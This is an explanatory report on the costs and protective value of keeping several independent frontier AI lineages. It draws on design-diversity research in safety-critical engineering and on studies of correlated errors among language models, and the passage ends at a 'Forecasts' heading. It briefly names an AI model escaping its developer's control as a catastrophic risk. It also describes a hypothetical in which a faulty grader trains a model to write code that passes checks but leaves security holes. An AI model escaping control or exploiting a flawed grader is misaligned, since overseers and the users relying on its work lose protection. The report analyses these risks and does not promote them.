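# The practical costs of keeping many independent frontier AI lineages

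## What is a frontier AI lineage, and why keep several?

A frontier AI lineage is a family of leading AI models that one developer trains from scratch and keeps building on, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the best performance of the day. Keeping several lineages may be safer than keeping one, because a flaw in one may be absent from the others. It is also expensive and creates safety risks, since rivals may hurry one another and each additional developer is another place from which somebody could steal a dangerous model. Whether the protection justifies the expense and risks depends first on what counts as a separate lineage, and company names are a poor guide to that.

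### From pretraining to successor

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training therefore lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. By the end the model can continue almost any text, including computer code, but it is not yet a good assistant.

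In later training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of what users notice about a model comes from this stage, such as what it refuses and how it behaves when it works unattended. Some flaws also come from this stage, because a grader that rewards the wrong behavior trains the model to get better at it.

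A lineage also includes a model's successors. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the October model is the July model with more post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. The two models therefore share their pretraining. If Moonshot pretrained its next Kimi from scratch, that model would inherit no weights, but it would still belong to the same lineage because it would inherit Moonshot's text collection, its graders and its researchers' opinions about what works. Flaws could pass to the new model through these as well.

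### Why a copy does not count

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Some developers allow this by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. A firm that downloads Kimi K3, trains it a little further on insurance claims (fine-tuning) and sells the result under its own brand has not created a new lineage. The firm is much closer to a deployer, meaning a company, agency or person that puts a model to use without having trained it. Its insurance model probably makes the same mistakes as Kimi K3, unless the fine-tuning happened to affect them.

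Distillation is a less obvious kind of copying, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without needing access to its weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 scored 79.8% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. The largest of the distilled models scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and the smallest scored 28.9% and 33.8%. The training takes about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining run. The distilled models combine Alibaba's pretraining with DeepSeek's reasoning, and add nothing that was not already in one or the other. A developer can discard answers it finds to be wrong before training on the rest, but mistakes that its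 checks miss may pass to the new model.

Real cases are often mixed. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have gathered as many as 100 billion tokens that way. That would not make MiniMax's models copies of Claude, because reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require a developer to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and these companies also run their own experiments. It seems fairest to count their models as separate lineages that may have absorbed a good deal of a rival's behaviour, and to expect less protection from them than from the same number of fully independent lineages.

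### Who trains frontier models

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, along with four technology giants that train their own models: Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul regards the frontier itself as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese field is far more crowded. It includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. All of them maintain model families, though that alone does not establish how much of each family the company built from scratch.

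Europe has one developer near this group, Mistral of France. Its Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters (weights), is a clear case of an independent lineage. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Mistral called it competitive with the strongest open models anywhere. In *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, however, Downing (2026) reports that independent testers ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

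Those testers were Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into a single index. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index, with these scores among the results:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
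| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Such rankings are soon out of date. Three weeks later Google had a model that scored 61, but it ranked only third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

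The leading American models are usually some months ahead of everyone else's. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own capabilities index, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank.

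The choice of test explains some of this. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index, three points below the leader (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Within days it was twelve points behind on the new version, which relies more on private questions that developers cannot have trained on. Kimi still came top in one of the nine component tests, so it is not a weak model. But a lineage can look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than it is in use, which matters to anyone counting on it as a substitute.

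### A hidden flaw, with and without rivals

Suppose the developer of lineage A makes a mistake in reinforcement learning. The automatic tests that grade its model's code never check what happens when a user's login expires, so the model learns to write programs that sometimes leave expired sessions open. The developer's evaluations miss this because the same people wrote them and forgot the same case. A payments company then uses model A to write its software.

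If the company also has model A review the software, it will probably approve it, because code like this always got full marks in training. A reviewer from lineage B, whose developer wrote different tests, has a decent chance of flagging the open session. If it does, the company investigates and complains, and A's developer fixes its grader.

Or perhaps nobody catches the fault, and thieves begin to exploit it a year later. If every payments company relied on A, all of them are exposed at once, and the tool they would use for the repair cannot detect the fault. If only a third of them relied on A, the others carry on and the exposed firms can use B to fix their code, so the second lineage contains the harm. This works only if B is good enough to take over. On a test of scientific research tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra passed 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 13%, so a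 laboratory that had built its work around GPT-6 Astra could not just switch to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Both rescues rest on decorrelated failure: different systems fail on different occasions, so that one still works when another does not. Say that each reviewer lets a given serious fault through with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their failures is ρ, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Then the chance that both miss the fault is

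*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1% and failures are independent, both reviewers miss one fault in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about eleven in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.5 to about fifty. At a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing, but most of the advantage is lost well before the two models are close to identical.

All this assumes that harm occurs only if every system fails. But one failure is enough for some of the worst harms, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a weapon. Three independent lineages, each with a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, have a combined chance of nearly 3%, compared with 1% for three identical ones if they always fail together. An extra lineage protects people from these harms only if its models help stop the one that has gone wrong.

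### Companies, lineages and difference

The number of companies, the number of lineages, and how much the lineages differ are separate quantities. Gul says China's crowded industry has "no single point of failure" for national competitiveness, since one or two companies could fumble badly without removing the country from the frontier. That is true because there are many companies. It would still be true if all their models had the same blind spots, but then the payments company would gain nothing by choosing a reviewer from among them.

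The leading lineages do seem to differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in programming. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the time before GPT-5.6 begins its answer grows with the square of the input's length, while for Claude 5 it grows almost in proportion, which suggests that the two developers built their models differently. Neither finding settles much about shared flaws, because models with different strengths or designs can still make the same mistakes. To learn about those flaws, researchers need to measure how often rival models go wrong together.

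There are also reasons to expect lineages to be similar. Developers pretrain on much of the same public text, and researchers change employers, taking their knowledge with them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months. Developers also share data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and that SpaceX, whose AI arm trains a rival lineage, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A failure in one data centre could therefore interrupt more than one lineage.

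Each additional company or lineage adds costs, even if it adds little protection, because protection depends on how much the lineages differ. A company that only holds a copy of another company's closed model is one more site to guard. A company that starts a lineage has to pay for pretraining, the many experiments that come before it and the safety testing afterwards. It pays the same whether its models have new blind spots or the usual ones. A dozen lineages could therefore cost the full amount and provide only the protection of two or three.

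### The price of one more

Five costs come up often. With more competitors, each developer may move faster or take less care for fear of losing the race. Developers spend money and computing power rediscovering what their rivals already know. Safety researchers and the computing power for their experiments are scarce, so having more developers leaves each with less of both. Each additional set of weights is another that could be stolen or that a developer could lose control of. A crowded market may also draw users to models that are weaker or less tested than the ones they would otherwise have used.

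These costs are best weighed one lineage at a time, because hardly anybody can choose whether the world has many lineages or only one. A government decides whether to pay for a national model, a competition authority decides whether to let two developers merge, and a cloud company decides whether to rent a newcomer the processors it needs. Each decision adds or removes a single lineage.

How much another lineage helps can vary greatly from one to the next. Suppose that a tenth of the misses by the earlier reviewers, which each miss 1% of faults, have a cause common to every lineage, such as a bad coding habit found throughout the public text they learned from. One reviewer misses 100 faults in 10,000. Adding a second lineage reduces that to about 11, and a third reduces it to 10. Adding more lineages with the same common cause brings no further reduction, although each costs about as much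 to build as the one before. A new lineage that avoided the common cause, for example by pretraining on very different text, would reduce the number below 10 even if it were the tenth one added.

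## What has deliberate design diversity cost and achieved in safety-critical engineering?

Engineers who design airliners, railway signals and nuclear reactors have long paid to build the same function in two or more different ways, so that one design fault does not disable every version. They call this design diversity. Fitting several copies of a single design protects against wear, because copies seldom wear out at the same moment, but it does not protect against a mistake in the design, because every copy contains it.

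The best-studied method for software is N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a much simpler program, the voter, compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that the individual versions hardly needed to be good, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

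### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads the positions of radar reflections, checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through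 several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127 if the programs had failed independently. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

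Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when the computer rounds. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because they involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart.

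Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed that this had been a test of N-version programming. They called the programming process casual, said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software, and thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Their own group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced six flight-control programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults the group removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

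Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs. Two quite different faults can spoil the same output, and often did in Knight and Leveson's data, so the number of identical faults is a poor measure of how often versions fail together. The UCLA group had not reported testing how often its versions did so. Its specification was also 64 pages long, partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's students had. When NASA collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, with Kelly on the team, it reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

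Knight and Leveson won the argument about independence, but their critics were right that careful development helps. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment that followed the UCLA group's revised method. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of its 12 versions had no known faults, so no known fault could make two versions fail together.

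The specification is another common source of trouble. In a project Bishop worked on, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. When the teams tested the programs against one another, every fault they found came from something the specification left out or left unclear. Five of these faults were in only one program, because the teams had guessed differently, but two were in two programs.

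A recent repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment casts some doubt on their view that the specification was not to blame. They were confident of this because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents running 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to passages that are especially hard or ambiguous, and the students in the original experiment may have had trouble with some of the same passages.

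### Why hard inputs spoil independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that versions should be expected to fail together even if their authors never exchange a word. Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*. If a manager picks two of these programs independently, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Inputs vary, so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square, E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², and therefore

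P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so the first term is what the joint failure rate would be if versions failed independently. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that no version ever fails on the easiest 99% of inputs, and that a tenth of versions fail on each of the hard inputs that remain. The average version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or 100 in a million, so adding the second version reduces failures tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

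This happens because if the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, and the second version has a one-in-ten chance of failing on it too. In the earlier formula for two reviewers, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. Neither version was copied from the other, and on any particular input they still fail independently.

Variation in difficulty also raises the number of versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000, and calculated that 17 versions would have to vote to get below one failure in a billion. Five would have been enough if versions failed independently. Adding versions can even do harm, because on an input where more than half of all possible programs fail, a larger vote is more likely to produce the wrong result.

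### Forcing versions to differ

All this assumes that both versions come from the same pool of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager instead makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own hard inputs. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure proportions under methods A and B, the chance that a version from each fails on the same random input is

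P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example above, suppose method B also has 1% of inputs on which a tenth of its versions fail, but a different 1% from A's. A version from A and a version from B then never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, the two fail together 50 times in a million, which is much worse than independence but half the rate for two versions from A.

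Negative covariance occurs, but nobody has found a way to produce it reliably. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one only in data from a rather contrived experiment. Bishop found some pairs of faults in the reactor programs that, by luck, never coincided, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0.

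The second method also has to be good. If B's versions fail on 15% of A's hard inputs, a mixed pair fails 150 times in a million, compared with 100 for two versions from A, even if B's worst inputs are different from A's.

Choosing a different programming language, which is probably the easiest difference to impose, seems to achieve little. Bishop found hardly any relation between the language and the number of common faults. In the experiment with coding agents, too, changing the language evidently did not change what was hard about the problem. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and got 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. The total across all the programs was 429, so at least 416 of those inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every one of the three languages.

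### What the extra versions cost

According to Shape of Code, *N* independent versions traditionally cost about *N* times as much as one. The 1986 experiment gives some idea of the labor behind that cost. On average, the students recorded 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 designing and writing the program, and 26.6 debugging and testing it. At that rate, three versions take about 143 hours instead of 48, not counting the time needed to build a voter.

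Writing the specification is the main cost that does not grow with the number of versions, since all the teams use the same one. But the specification has to be clearer than usual, because any ambiguity could make the versions disagree, and somebody has to answer the teams' questions. In the NASA experiment, the 20 teams asked an average of 150 questions each, or about 3,000 in total. A better specification and procedure reduced this to 11 per team in the later flight-control experiment.

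Having several versions removes one slow part of testing, which is working out the right answer for every test case. Engineers can instead run all the versions and investigate only where they disagree. When Bishop and his colleagues went back to early versions of the reactor programs, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults. On the launch interceptor programs, a stricter procedure that required a majority vote found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as more laborious methods. But if two versions make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the test passes, so this kind of testing is weakest against the faults that voting also cannot correct.

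Costs continue after delivery because any change to the specification means changing and retesting every version. A team that overlooks a change introduces a new fault, as happened in the UCLA study. The versions must also make compatible choices. If two trains approach a junction, it may be equally safe to hold either one, but a signalling system cannot combine outputs from a program that holds the first with outputs from a program that holds the second. Designers therefore add points at which the versions must agree before continuing, but each one reduces the versions' freedom to differ.

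### Three versions or one better one

Despite correlated failures, every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of in 2001 found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. The size of the gain varied a good deal:

| Experiment | Versions available | Average reduction in failures with three versions | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
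| Launch interceptor, students | 27 | 19-fold | Littlewood and colleagues |
| NASA inertial guidance | 20 | 4-fold | Bishop |
| Later flight-control experiment | 12 | 13-fold | Bishop |
| Launch interceptor, coding agents | 48 | 3-fold | Ron and colleagues |

Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 17,296 possible trios of agents' programs, 11,844 never failed, so nearly all the remaining risk was in the other third. Some of the students' programs were more reliable on their own than some trios. The estimates also depend on how they are made. The average failure rates that Knight and Leveson quote for the NASA programs imply a gain of about 30-fold, far above Bishop's figure.

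The money for three versions of a program could instead fund one better version. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diversity is the better investment because versions of ordinary quality, voting together, would be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art program, and by a wider margin as the reliability target rose. This is plausible because debugging finds the most frequent faults first, so each further round of testing tends to achieve less. A study of IBM systems found that a third of the faults it identified would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Finding such faults one at a time is slow, but voting can mask them even if nobody has found them.

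Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, doubted that the advantage always grows as programs improve. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the students' programs one by one. The gain from voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold and later rose as high as 92-fold, which on the whole supports Hatton. The NASA programs showed the opposite pattern. Using three versions cut the failure rate 64-fold in a simulated condition where an average version failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, but only halved it in another where an average version failed on 38 in a million. The faults that remain in good programs may well be the ones that nearly all developers make.

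Knight and Leveson complained in their reply that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing or mathematical proof. Without that comparison, nobody can settle the argument in general. Bishop's arithmetic gives a rule of thumb that fits my reading of the evidence. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, so does a majority of three, and the extra versions gain nothing by this measure. If each has a 99% chance, a faulty majority is about 30 times less likely than a faulty single program.

 

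Diversity therefore adds most to programs that are already good, and it cannot replace careful work on each of them.

### Airliners and reactors

Some aircraft makers have adopted design diversity and others have not. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. The system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, since the crew could still land without it. Airbus went further with the A320, A330 and A340. According to Bishop, one flight-control computer on these aircraft monitors another that runs different software. If their outputs differ too much, that pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over.

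Boeing considered software diversity for its 777 but decided against it. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. This objection is serious because programs that correctly implement the same wrong requirement will all produce the same wrong output. Boeing did use different types of processor, as Airbus did, so it rejected diversity only where it thought isolation would do more harm than good.

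Reactor protection is an easier case because a reactor can be shut down to a safe state. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly use parallel channels, each of which reads the plant's instruments separately and can trigger a shutdown. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that operate separate shutdown mechanisms. Either system can act without a vote, so protection fails only if both miss the danger. This also makes false alarms more common, since either system can stop the reactor by mistake.

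Regulators have generally allowed diversity without requiring it. The 1992 civil aviation guidelines let a manufacturer offer diversity in place of some standard checks, but only if it demonstrates the benefit. Airbus treated software diversity as an additional reason for confidence and did not rely on it to get its aircraft certified.

The benefit of design diversity is hard to demonstrate because the reliability targets are so strict. To be 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers must see it handle about 46,000 in a row without failing, which is laborious but feasible. A catastrophic failure of an airliner's flight controls should happen less than once in a billion hours, so the equivalent test would have to run for 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical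 Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that diverse versions fail independently at such levels of reliability.

The operating record is encouraging but limited. According to Littlewood and colleagues, by 2001 there were no reports of software design faults causing a catastrophe in a system with diverse versions of its software. Versions had sometimes disagreed in service. Manufacturers said the software faults they found were not dangerous, but they published little data. These systems might have been just as safe with one carefully tested program.

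### From one owner to many rivals

The mathematics applies to AI models with little change. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of lineages that fail on task *x*. If θ(*x*) varies because some tasks are harder than others, two lineages will fail together more often than independence predicts. This holds even if their developers share no data, staff or methods, so it is unreasonable to assume that rival models' failures are uncorrelated.

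Airbus decided how many versions to have, paid for all of them, told the teams how to differ and built the mechanism that turns a disagreement into a safe action. No one does this for frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose the methods they think best, and when one finds a better method, the others have a strong incentive to adopt it. Most users also consult a single model and act on its answer, so a second lineage does not correct the first unless someone builds a system to check one against the other.

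A deployer can do that on a small scale. The payments company in the earlier example could refuse to release any code from model A until model B had approved it. This resembles the reactor arrangement because holding back the code is usually safe. The approach would be harder to apply to a business plan or a research proposal, because two models can give different but equally good answers, just as two signalling programs can hold different trains. Disagreement between the models is then weak evidence that either is wrong.

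Competition adds to some costs of keeping many AI lineages and offsets others. Two software teams at Airbus do not compete for customers, and one manager can delay the aircraft until both have finished. Rival AI developers have no common manager, and any of them may lose business by waiting. The price of *N* versions does not include that loss. But a spare flight-control program is useful only as protection, while an AI lineage earns money from its own customers, so society may get whatever protection it offers without paying the full cost.

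Boeing's objection also applies to rival AI developers. They keep many of their methods secret, which helps preserve differences between their models but can also stop one developer from warning another about a mistake both have made. Unlike separate teams at an aircraft company, they have no shared project manager to report it to.

Coding agents have made extra programs cheap. Ron and colleagues generated 69 candidates, which would once have required 69 programmers. This makes it much cheaper to use existing lineages, but not to train another one. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would duplicate only the most critical functions. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a backup version prevented about 70% of the main program's failures without needing all of its functions. An independent model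 that only checks other models' work might likewise cost much less than another full frontier lineage, provided that it is capable enough to recognise their mistakes.

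## How independent are the failures of rival AI models?

Rival models usually fail on the same tasks far more often than they would by chance. Researchers have measured this using exam questions, programming problems, forecasts and judgements of other models' answers. There is much less evidence about dangerous behaviour than about ordinary mistakes.

### Two, three and five models

Recall that if two models each fail on a proportion *p* of tasks, and their failure correlation is ρ, then

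P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each fail on 10% of tasks, both fail on 1% of tasks when the correlation between their failures is 0, and on 5.5% when it is 0.5. The second model therefore succeeds on 90% of the tasks the first one fails when the correlation is 0, but on only 45% when it is 0.5.

With three or more models, ρ no longer determines how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate can differ between groups of models with the same failure rates and the same correlation between every pair. If three models each fail on 10% of tasks and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three could fail together on anything from 1% to 5.5% of tasks. At the low end, failures mostly come in twos and the third model succeeds, while at the high end the third model fails whenever the other two do.

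Any figure for a larger group therefore needs an assumption about why the models fail together. Chen considers the possibility that a fraction π of tasks defeats every model, while on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. Then

P(all *n* fail) = π + (1 − π)α*ⁿ*.

A failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 imply that π is about 5.3% and α is 5%. Difficulty might instead vary smoothly from task to task, as Eckhardt and Lee's model allows. The last column below assumes a beta distribution for difficulty, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

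| Models | All fail, ρ = 0 | All fail, ρ = 0.5, some tasks defeat every model | All fail, ρ = 0.5, difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. On two sets of exam questions, Chen found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models from nine developers. Pairs of models from different developers also averaged 0.46 and 0.38, only slightly less than the 0.53 and 0.40 for pairs from the same developer.

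There is also some evidence that every model fails on certain tasks. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1%. However, 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

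For every multiple-choice science question, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. But when Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, one model will often pick the right answer by luck, and nobody can rely on that for protection.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models make the same mistakes. The study used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions), as well as 20 models' ratings of how well résumés suited job descriptions. When two models both erred on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace,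 where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

How often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong is a different measure from ρ, because it leaves out how often both err. It matters for checking because a user who sees two different wrong answers can tell that something is wrong, while two identical ones look like confirmation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

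More accurate models also had more similar errors, even if they came from different developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were about 14 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, a common developer had the larger effect, adding about 7 points, compared with about 5 for accuracy. Whether two models had the same developer was not a reliable guide to how similar their errors were. For example, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

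The models good enough to replace a failed leader may therefore be the ones most likely to fail with it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which people had already settled on a preference. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.20. Between a frontier model and a small one, the error correlation was 0.07.

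On the face of it, the small models make better backups. For two models with different failure rates, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). With Hossain and colleagues' averages, it gives these results for a frontier judge that errs 8% of the time:

| Second judge | Both wrong | Judges disagree | First judge wrong, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 4.8% | 6.5% | 50% |
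| A small open-weight model | 3.6% | 35% | 13% |
| A coin | 4.0% | 50% | 8% |

Pairing a frontier model with the small model leaves fewer errors that both miss than pairing it with a second frontier model, but so does pairing it with random coin flips. Neither the small model nor the coin is much use, because nearly all their objections are false alarms and somebody has to investigate each one. A second frontier model objects far less often, and half its objections are correct. Strong backups therefore protect less than their accuracy suggests, but they are still the better choice for most purposes, because independence is useful only in a model that is also good.

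The correlation of 0.56 may be partly an artefact. On another set of pairs, about safety, the three frontier models matched the official preference only 71% of the time, and their correlation was 0.60. Some of those official preferences may have been debatable, and the models may have shared good reasons for disagreeing with them.

### Programs written by different models

Code is a better test because a program's output is either right or wrong. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded any program that failed three basic tests and then simulated majority votes among the rest. Voting raised reliability from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five, which is about 44% of the gain that independent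 failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Using different models therefore improved reliability, while using different prompts made almost no difference.

The failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, where a programmer would most want a second opinion.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures in programming, while weak ones tended to make the same simple mistakes. This contradicts the results on exams and judging. Many of their models were small or a few years old, so errors may become less alike as models stop making simple mistakes, then more alike again near the frontier. Programming may also differ from answering questions. Running the same programming test on the current leading models would help to settle this,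 but nobody has done so yet.

In the repeat of the launch interceptor experiment, many of the programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different companies' coding tools, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs written with the same tool, the figure was 34 out of 52. But 50 of the 158 pairs showed no positive correlation between their failures, so some combinations would have protected very well.

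### Forecasts

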